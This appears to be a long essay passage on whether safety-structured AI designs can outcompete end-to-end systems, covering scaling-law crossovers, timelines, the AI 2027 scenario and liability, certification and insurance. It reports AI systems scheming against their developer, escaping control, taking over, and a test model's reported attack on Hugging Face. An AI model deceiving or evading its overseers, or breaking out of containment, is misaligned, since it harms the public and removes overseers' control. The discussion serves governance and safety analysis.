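C* = (A_e / A_s)^(1 / (α_e − α_s)).

If effective computation grows g-fold a year, the crossing is ln C* / ln g years away.

For example, if the end-to-end system's error is 1.5 times the structured system's today and the exponents differ by 0.05, the curves cross at about 3,300 times today's computation, which is three years away when g is 15. If the exponents differ by only 0.02, they cross at about 640 million times today's computation, which is 7.5 years away with the same g. The table varies all three inputs. No one has measured any of them for a safe design that starts ahead.

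| Ratio of errors today | Gap 0.05, g = 15 | Gap 0.05, g = 5 | Gap 0.02, g = 15 | Gap 0.02, g = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.5 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 2 | 5.1 years | 8.6 years | 12.8 years | 21.5 years |

The answers run from 16 months to more than 21 years, and experiments may not narrow that range much. In the simulations of falling and colliding objects, the exponents of the ordinary and the equivariant network differed by 0.032, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped, so a forecaster with data that good still couldn't tell which column applied.

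The advantage also fades gradually. In the three-year example, the end-to-end system starts with 1.5 times as many errors as the structured one, then has 1.3 times as many after one year and 1.1 times after two. The two are level after three years, and the end-to-end system takes another three to get as far ahead as it was once behind. Few customers would notice when it takes the lead, so a cautious developer might keep the structured design for a year or two longer.

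The formula gives an amount of computation, and the date depends on how fast developers reach it. If a chip shortage or an agreement limited growth in computation to a doubling each year, the crossing would be almost 12 years away instead of three.

### A pair of designs that people have measured

The closest real example is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which wasn't designed for safety. LSTMs read a text in order and carry a running memory forward, and they were the leading language models before the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes and fitted a power law to each. The LSTM had the smaller A (39.7 against 86.2) and the smaller α (0.067 against 0.093), as in the derivation.

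Putting those values into the formula gives a crossing at roughly 10^13 operations. The team's fits begin at 10^16, so the transformer was already ahead at every scale they measured. The formula predicts an advantage for the LSTM only in networks too small to be useful. A structured design with a smaller A may similarly have no lead at any useful budget, and only a test at realistic scale would show this.

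After the crossing, the LSTM fell behind quickly. It needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, but such extrapolations are sensitive to the exponents used. The team estimated that all the improvements it studied made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, with performance at 10^16 operations held fixed, moved that estimate to anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

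Most changes to a network barely affect its scaling exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from the transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had also concluded from historical data that changes in exponents contributed little to progress. If a safety structure is like most changes, the exponents are nearly equal and the curves may never cross, in which case whichever design starts ahead stays ahead.

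Many safe designs start at a disadvantage because, like Steerling's concept layer and OpenAI's sparse networks, they need extra computation from the start. For such designs, it is useful to compare the delay this causes with the developer's lead.

### Short and long timelines

If very powerful AI is two or three years away, even the three-year crossing comes late enough, and the difficulty is having a safe design ready. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. He assumes better versions of existing tools, but no scientific breakthrough in safety and no change in the core architecture.

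Hobbhahn still suggests that companies accept higher costs to keep a model's chain of thought readable, up to twice the cost for ordinary uses and five times for high-stakes ones. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with his assumption that companies won't wait more than three months, because such companies may not accept those costs either.

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* goes further, advising an imaginary responsible developer, Magma, to scale up its AI aggressively until AI has sped up software research more than threefold. Until then, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including getting ready to have its AI do safety research. Such a plan leaves little room for a new architecture. Short timelines favour structure that developers can add to existing systems, such as monitors, limits on an agent's permissions and gatekeepers for narrow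 tasks.

Longer timelines leave time to develop something like Scientist AI, but computation keeps growing in the meantime. If a design would lose its advantage in three years and takes two years to build, it leads for only one year. If computation grew fivefold each year for fifteen years, it would multiply about 30 billion times, past both crossings in the example above. Over that long, a temporary advantage helps little, and a safe design needs an exponent at least as good as its rival's.

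The argument from a temporary advantage is strongest if powerful AI arrives after somebody has finished the safe design but before its advantage has faded. Developers can't plan for that period, since nobody knows when it will begin or end. ARIA's cancelled award for certified controllers illustrates the risk of missing it.

### How much lead there is to spend

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can adopt a less efficient design without losing first place. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they provide for safety work. Plan A provides about ten years through strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a less willing company works with whatever computation it can get.

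Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months. The leader's nearest closed rival is usually less than four months behind, so four months is closer to a maximum than to a typical lead. The true lead could be longer if open models do better on benchmarks than in real work, or if the leader has a much stronger unreleased model.

If compute grows g-fold each year, a lead of L years can offset a compute penalty of up to a factor of g^L. The table gives this maximum penalty for several leads.

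| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Largest penalty if g = 5 | Largest penalty if g = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | Lower end of Plan C | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | Open-weight lag | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | Upper end of Plan C | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 years | Upper end of Plan B | 125 | 3,375 |

A company acting alone could perhaps afford Hobbhahn's doubling of costs, but a network that needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation would take a government-backed lead of several years. The table also understates the lead needed, because it assumes that the safe design is already finished and that the company uses its whole lead on it.

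*Distillation of the AI 2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises a rough plan for a company that leads by one to twelve months. The company keeps scaling until its AI could, if it were trustworthy, take over both AI research and safety research, and only then pauses, for most but not all of its lead. A month of pausing is more useful at that point because more capable AI can do more safety work in it. According to the roadmap, this probably won't be enough, and a takeover by misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome.

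### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) works through a case like this. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 does AI research 70 times as fast as people would without it. Agent-4 reasons in internal states that people can't read, and evidence builds up that it is working against the company. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

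OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, which has to think in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold. It is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as Agent-4's did, but anyone can see what it is planning. Researchers try different ways of training it and read its reasoning to see which goals it has learned. By January 2028 they have produced Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

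OpenBrain loses its lead because of the change and regains it through more computing power, not a better design. The US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computation rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. By February, its next model speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

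The next model, Safer-3, is no longer readable. It uses a more advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's, and people rely on Safer-2 to understand it. By then, the readable design has been at the frontier for about four months. In April, Safer-3's successor is far more intelligent than any person, and AI has written most of the argument that this successor is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind to allow a delay.

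A scenario can't show that a strategy would work. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the speeds and dates are their guesses. They wrote this ending to show how people might stay in control, and they say it isn't a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the plan the same team published in July 2026.

The story is still useful because it shows what its outcome depends on. Safer-1 contributes less than a third as much to research as Agent-4, and OpenBrain survives this disadvantage only because a government takes computing power from its competitors. The outcome also requires researchers to turn a readable but misaligned model into an aligned one within about three months. If that step had taken a year, DeepCent would have overtaken OpenBrain long before Safer-2 was ready.

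### When AI does the research

*AI 2027* relies on AI to do most of the intellectual work of making AI safe. Real companies have begun to move in this direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, summarises a workshop whose participants concluded that the leading developers increasingly use AI to speed up AI research, and that this could give any developer doing so a rapidly compounding advantage. OpenAI claims that its agents do three days of work for each day its researchers work, which is consistent with that conclusion. But this doesn't mean research moves three or four times as fast, because experiments still take computing time and people still choose among them.

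Automated research could bring the crossing forward. Better methods account for a factor of three in the 15-fold yearly growth. If AI tripled the pace at which methods improve, that factor would become 27 and yearly growth would be 135-fold. The crossing would then come after about 20 months instead of three years.

That is probably too fast, because better methods depend on larger computing budgets more than the calculation assumes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports an estimate that new methods made training about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. For a developer whose budget had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same methods would have made training only 155 times as efficient. Many more AI researchers working with the same chips might therefore find fewer improvements than we would expect from their number. Forethought adds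 that nobody has comparable measurements for the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, and that a much larger budget might also make possible methods nobody can yet foresee.

The same AI researchers could improve the structured design. If they cut its error by a fifth, the ratio in the example would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9, and the crossing would come after 4.6 years instead of 3. With both effects together, it would come after about 2.6 years, close to the original 3. Safe designs might even gain more, because so few people have worked on them. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A neglected design can therefore look worse than it is.

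Cheap research labour would help some structures much more than others. AI can already label training data with concepts, draft specifications and search for proofs, work that used to take people a great deal of time. It can't remove the part of the penalty for sparse networks that comes from hardware, or replace a human audit of a world model if people are doing the audit because they don't yet trust the AI. An AI can also run thousands of experiments to reduce prediction error without waiting for anyone, because prediction error is easy to score automatically, but experiments on whether people can follow a network's reasoning are slower.

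Companies will also decide what their AI works on. In an interview recorded in October 2025, 80,000 Hours and the researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed the developers' plan to use their AI for safety research once it is capable enough. None of the developers had committed a particular share of their AI's labour to this. If nearly all of that labour goes into the end-to-end systems they already sell, automated research will widen the gap.

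### After the critical period

A safe design that later loses to competitors has helped only if the people who used it changed what came next. In *AI 2027*, Safer-2's job is to help build and check a successor whose safety no longer depends on readable reasoning. Developers can give up readable reasoning once they have such a successor. The danger is that they give it up because a rival is close, before anyone knows that the successor is safe without it.

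According to the AI 2040 roadmap, if the alignment tax stays high, a leader that knew how to build safe AI could offer the method to its competitors, but those racing hard would refuse it, and their AI would probably escape human control. The leader would then have to outpace them despite the tax, persuade governments to bar them or require the safe method, or sabotage them. A temporary lead therefore gives the leader time to reduce the tax or reach an agreement, but if neither happens, the original problem returns with more powerful systems.

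An agreement to hold back the better-scaling design would get harder to keep as computation grew. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, so researchers would almost certainly notice it. It raises this objection to AI 2040's proposal to increase the largest training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing the discovery of new methods. Under that proposal, training runs would pass 3,300 times today's computation, the point where the better-scaling design pulls ahead, in about five years, and the temptation to switch would keep growing after that.

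A limit on the size of training runs avoids this problem, because a design that scales better gains little if nobody may scale it. One proposed treaty would cap runs at 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters expect the computation needed for a given ability to fall by a factor of three every year. Forethought expects a slower fall under a cap, since so much past progress depended on growing budgets, and therefore sees less need to restrict research.

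## Whether law, liability and demand for assurance can change what wins

A cap on training runs would take away the advantage of a design that scales well. Governments and customers can also change which design wins without limiting computation, by changing how profitable each one is. The argument against engineered safety structure assumes that buyers look only at capability and price and that no authority intervenes. These are assumptions about markets and governments, not neural networks. Regulators can keep a system off the market until its maker supplies evidence of safety, courts can make developers pay for accidents, and customers who fear accidents can pay extra for assurance.

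### Certification before sale

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Manufacturers usually satisfy the regulator about software by following DO-178C, a standard with five levels based on how much harm a failure could do. At the strictest level, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, developers have to meet 71 objectives. They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A program that opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the engine is running needs three tests: one where both conditions are true, one where only the pressure is high, and one where only the engine is running. At the lowest level, where a failure can't affect safety, developers have no objectives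 to meet.

Under such a rule, extra capability doesn't help a manufacturer that lacks the evidence. Suppose a learned flight controller would cut an airline's fuel use by 5%, but nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements. Airlines can't use it at any price, so a conventional controller wins even though it burns more fuel.

The standard also makes some architectures cheaper to certify than others. If engineers can show that a fault in the cabin entertainment system can't spread to the flight controls, they can certify the entertainment software at a less demanding level. A learned controller with a verified backup would benefit in the same way, since the strictest evidence would mostly concern the backup and the mechanism that switches to it.

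A large neural network can't meet these requirements directly, because nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on someone else's language model may also find that the supplier has changed the model since the review. Evaluators therefore often argue only that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. If it replaces another AI that nobody certified, this comparison provides little evidence of safety.

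Applying aviation's rules to AI would exclude nearly every large learned model from the uses those rules covered, giving designs with provable parts a protected market. But loosening the rules enough to admit language models would remove most of that protection, so regulation's effect on AI architecture depends on which evidence regulators accept.

### What an accident costs the developer

Liability leaves the choice of design to the developer but changes what each choice costs. Suppose one design has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and a safer design has a 0.1% chance. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, its expected cost falls from $500 million to $50 million a year, so the safer design is worth $450 million a year. But if the developer can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, the expected cost falls from $100 million to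 $10 million, and the safer design is worth only $90 million. In general, a design that cuts the yearly probability of an accident from p to q is worth

(p − q) × min(D, W),

where D is the damage and W is the most the developer can pay.

These sums can pay for some safety structures but not others. If the developer spends $500 million a year on computation to train one leading model, $450 million would cover a compute penalty of up to 1.9, and $90 million would cover one of up to 1.18. A sparse network with a penalty of 100 would cost an extra $49.5 billion, far more than even full liability would justify in this example.

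### Aguirre's safe harbours

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would make liability depend on how an AI system is designed. He thinks AI is most dangerous when one system is highly capable, general and autonomous. The developer of such a system would face strict liability and have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful. If several companies were responsible, the victim could recover the whole amount from any of them. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

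A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability if its system qualified for a safe harbour. Systems would qualify if they were weak, narrow or passive, if they used little computation, or if their developers could guarantee that they were safe and controllable. The developer would have to present a safety case to a public agency or an accredited auditor, unless the system qualified by using little computation. An AI that only predicts protein structures could qualify as narrow, and a system behind a gatekeeper could qualify if the proof covered the relevant dangers.

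This proposal links a developer's costs to the architecture of its systems more directly than any other discussed here, but deciding which systems qualify is difficult. Aguirre would count a system as passive only if it stayed passive after modest changes. Anyone with a suitable harness can turn a leading language model into an agent, so a chatbot built on one would probably fail this test even if its maker sold it only to answer questions. The rule would be strict enough to have an effect, but most of today's AI industry would have a strong reason to oppose it.

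Aguirre doesn't expect liability to be enough. He warns that lawsuits take years and would probably end in fines too small to matter to AI companies. He thinks large-scale risks to the public need regulation, as in aviation and medicine. Governments could introduce liability quickly, he argues, while they set up a licensing system that requires approval for the most capable systems both before training and before release. He would also prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations until an international agreement raised the limit.

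### Weil's punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for both, because they endanger others however careful people are. According to his essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law would treat AI differently. Victims would generally have to prove negligence, and courts could rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

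A developer that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt before paying for the harm, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Courts would base these damages on the catastrophic risk the developer had taken, and would impose them while it could still pay.

In the earlier example, the ordinary design has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, which is $40 billion more than the developer could pay. It therefore imposes an expected $400 million a year on other people. Suppose it also has a 5% chance each year of a small accident with the same cause, such as an agent that escapes briefly and does little harm. If courts add $8 billion to the damages for each small accident, the developer's expected payments rise by $400 million a year. If the safer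 design has a 0.5% chance of the small accident, its expected payments rise by $40 million. The safer design then saves the developer $360 million a year in added damages and $90 million in ordinary liability, which restores its full value of $450 million.

Weil concedes that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. In the example, a filter that stopped every small accident would save the developer $400 million a year but leave the 1% risk unchanged, and everyone else would lose the warnings those accidents could have provided. He proposes making the penalty depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would then need estimates of both that connection and the catastrophic risk. If experts disagreed about the risk by a factor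 of ten, the penalty in the example could range from $800 million to $8 billion.

Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities grow, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of one of his talks. If insurance raised the amount available to pay for an accident from $10 billion to $30 billion, the safer design would be worth $270 million a year, provided the insurer charged less to cover it.

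Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. Liability also has an advantage for new architectures, because a developer can choose any design that reduces accidents, without a regulator having to decide which designs are safe enough. But liability only motivates developers who believe the accident could happen. A chief executive who puts the yearly chance at one in a million will see almost no value in a safer design. For the most extreme risks, the case for setting rules in advance is more convincing.

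### When a safer alternative exists

American courts already consider a product's design in some cases. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that guidance published for judges in 1998 changed the test for a defective design. Courts that follow the guidance weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

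This test could make a safe design influential before many customers have adopted it. Suppose a non-profit shows that a guardrail prevents a certain kind of accident and adds 20% to the cost of running an agent. If a company that didn't use the guardrail then caused such an accident, the victim could present the guardrail as the reasonable alternative, and the company would have to explain why it hadn't spent the extra 20%. A readable network that cost 100 times as much would hardly help the victim's case. Researchers who reduce the alignment tax may therefore change the legal standard for other developers. Nobody can be sure, though, how courts will apply the test to AI, or whether they will treat every AI system as a product.

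### What the law rewarded at the end of 2026

The table lists the main measures that could affect a developer's choice of design.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Documents, logs and human oversight |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on sale after 9 December | Fewer injuries, whatever the design |
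| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed the legislature by September | Credible outside audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside assessment of safety controls |
| Private insurance | Some policies exclude AI | Test results and records of past losses |

The AI Act comes closest to a market-access rule. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that its high-risk category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, employment and education, and in the safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and assess whether the system conforms to the rules. Logging and oversight depend partly on design, so building a system that works in steps a person can follow and interrupt should make compliance easier. But a provider can also meet the logging and oversight duties with an opaque model, an activity log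 and a stop button. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, so until December 2027 the only reason they give anyone to pay for a safer architecture is to prepare for them.

Italy has gone further in some ways. Since September it has been a crime there to leave mandatory safeguards or human oversight out of a high-risk system if this endangers life. A person harmed by AI can sue the liability insurer directly, and courts can presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.

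The Product Liability Directive has a more general effect on design. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive treats software and AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet, as products. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that courts will consider cybersecurity, software updates and whether an AI system keeps learning after it is sold. The manufacturer remains responsible if a hacker exploits a flaw or if it fails to supply a necessary safety update.

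The directive's rules on evidence could favour designs that people can inspect. Under Germany's version, described in A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and it presumes the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. The directive also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. A company with a readable record of each decision may be able to do this by showing that its system worked properly, while a company that can't explain its own model may be unable to.

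However, the directive doesn't cover many of the harms that AI agents might cause. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an agent had attacked would need another legal basis. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. It reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves such losses to the customer. Countries are also implementing the directive at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as still at an early stage in October, and predicts that the old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years.

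### Insurers, auditors and operators

An insurer has a financial reason to care which design a developer uses. If it covers the first $10 billion of damage in the earlier example, it expects to pay out $100 million a year for the ordinary design and $10 million for the safer one. If it can't tell them apart and expects to sell equal numbers of policies for each, it has to charge at least $55 million a year for each policy to cover its expected payouts. The safer developer then overpays by $45 million a year, and would gain by spending less than that on evidence that convinced the insurer its design was safer.

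An accident-free record can't give an insurer enough evidence about rare accidents. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an accident is below 0.1%, an insurer would need about 3,000 system-years without one, which would take ten similar systems 300 years. The evidence has to come from how the system works, so this is where a design with checkable parts should have its greatest commercial advantage. A proof about a narrow system could give an insurer evidence that a decade of good behaviour can't, provided the world model is accurate.

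Insurers have so far responded to AI mostly by limiting their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the developer or its customer to pay for accidents, which may encourage caution, but it applies equally to safe and unsafe designs. Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German company, has offered insurance since 2018 that pays out when a model performs worse than promised. It examines the model's measured performance before setting a price, so this cover mainly rewards good test results, which opaque models can also achieve.

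Auditors could help create a market for better evidence if buyers trusted them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes two Californian bills on OpenAI's behalf. SB 813 would set up a process for choosing independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for the independence and accountability of AI auditors. Lehane also supports Illinois's SB 315, which he groups with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as common safeguards for other states to adopt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these measures directly favours an architecture, but an auditor might approve a system more quickly if its developer could prove some of its properties.

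OpenAI has agreed to outside assessment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Among the assessors, Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Such access makes it harder for a company to exaggerate, and it may also reveal how little anyone can show about an opaque model. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that has signed it can continue training whatever the assessors conclude.

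Outsiders still can't check most safety claims. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing remains inside the companies. If buyers can't distinguish a well-founded claim from an empty one, they won't pay extra for either, and a developer that has spent money on a safer architecture can't recover the cost. A machine-checked proof partly avoids this problem, because a customer can run the checker without trusting the developer. The customer must still judge whether the specification covers what matters.

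The operators of power grids and other critical systems are the most likely early customers for AI designed for safety. They lose far more from one disaster than they gain from slightly better average performance, and they already employ engineers who can judge a technical argument. Their demand could support such systems for particular industries. It would have much less influence on the companies that build general AI, unless these operators bought a large share of those companies' products.

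### Safety cases inside OpenAI

A developer can also demand evidence from its own researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI's proposal applies them earlier, when a model has no customers but may already be able to attack other systems.

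The guidelines barely cover the model's architecture. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, store records of its activity where it can't alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. They should prevent automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. Most of the engineered structure is around the model, as in the gatekeeper designs, but it lacks their proofs.

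By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed system. It also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

If OpenAI enforces this requirement, a design that is easier to justify will get through review sooner. Suppose an opaque model needs three months of review and a more readable one needs only one. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the two months saved would make up for needing about 1.3 times as much compute. That is enough to cover modest structure, such as a checker or a monitor, and it would give the company's researchers a practical reason to make models easier to understand.

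But OpenAI decides what evidence is sufficient, and it can lower the standard when a rival gets ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute hopes to develop shared practices that could later become formal standards, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Until somebody mandates them, a safety case is closer to a company's internal rule than to a certificate.

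### Systems that no customer buys

A developer may get much of the value of its most powerful AI from using it in its own research, where market-access rules often don't apply. The Product Liability Directive covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, so a model that escapes during testing may fall outside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on its legal duties, covers models it has released but only some risks from internal use. Buyers also can't demand evidence about a system they never see.

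Europe might have covered more of these cases with its AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir discussed the gaps this left, including harm during testing before release, with a member of the European Parliament and a policy researcher. Lawmakers disagree about whether to try again. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Stanciuc quotes a Green member who objected to treating safety rules as a barrier to progress.

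California is testing whether older laws apply to what AI developers do internally. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that the company's poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

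The state's financial penalties may matter less than its other demands. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, though the court could count many more violations. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, testing dangerous models carelessly could become more expensive. But the changes he seeks are secure test environments and better monitoring, which OpenAI could adopt while training the same kind of network.

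Regulation can also reach internal use by applying to the company instead of the product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. The rules would cover everything the company does at the frontier, including how it protects its secrets and watches for sabotage of its own safety systems. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

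This proposal would also avoid a perverse effect of rules based on the computation used for a particular model. If a readable network needs ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, it reaches a threshold of 10^26 operations when its ordinary equivalent has used 10^25. The safer design then faces stricter rules even though both networks have the same abilities. Aguirre's cap and his safe harbour for small training runs have the same disadvantage. A threshold based on a company's total spending makes this less likely, but it doesn't reward the safer design.

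### Foreign rivals and new entrants

A company can't escape a market-access rule by moving its offices. The Product Liability Directive applies to British and Swiss companies that sell in the EU, and importers are liable too if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A foreign rival with a cheaper, less safe design must accept the same liability or give up its European customers, so a large market can influence designs beyond its borders. The directive exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product may still be liable.

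These rules have much less effect on a foreign government or company that uses AI for its own purposes. A military project or an automated research laboratory may not need access to the European market. For such systems, a safe design would need either an international agreement or enough capability to compete without one. ARIA has concluded that timely consensus on gatekeepers is becoming less likely.

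Safety rules can also protect established companies from competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* interviews Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. He thinks many of the leading companies' safety concerns are genuine, but notes that these companies are calling for rules just as cheaper open models threaten their sales. Lehane accepts that a federal law shouldn't entrench established companies and wants it to cover only the few developers with the most capable systems.

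The objection is especially serious for new architectures, because small organisations are developing many of them. A $10 million audit would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run but double the cost of a $10 million run, so a company with an opaque frontier model could afford it more easily than a start-up testing a readable one. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but they would then gain no advantage from being safe until they grew large enough for the rules to apply. Lawmakers could instead let strong evidence about a design replace part of the usual testing. Aviation regulators already allow this through a supplement to DO-178C, which lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proofs.
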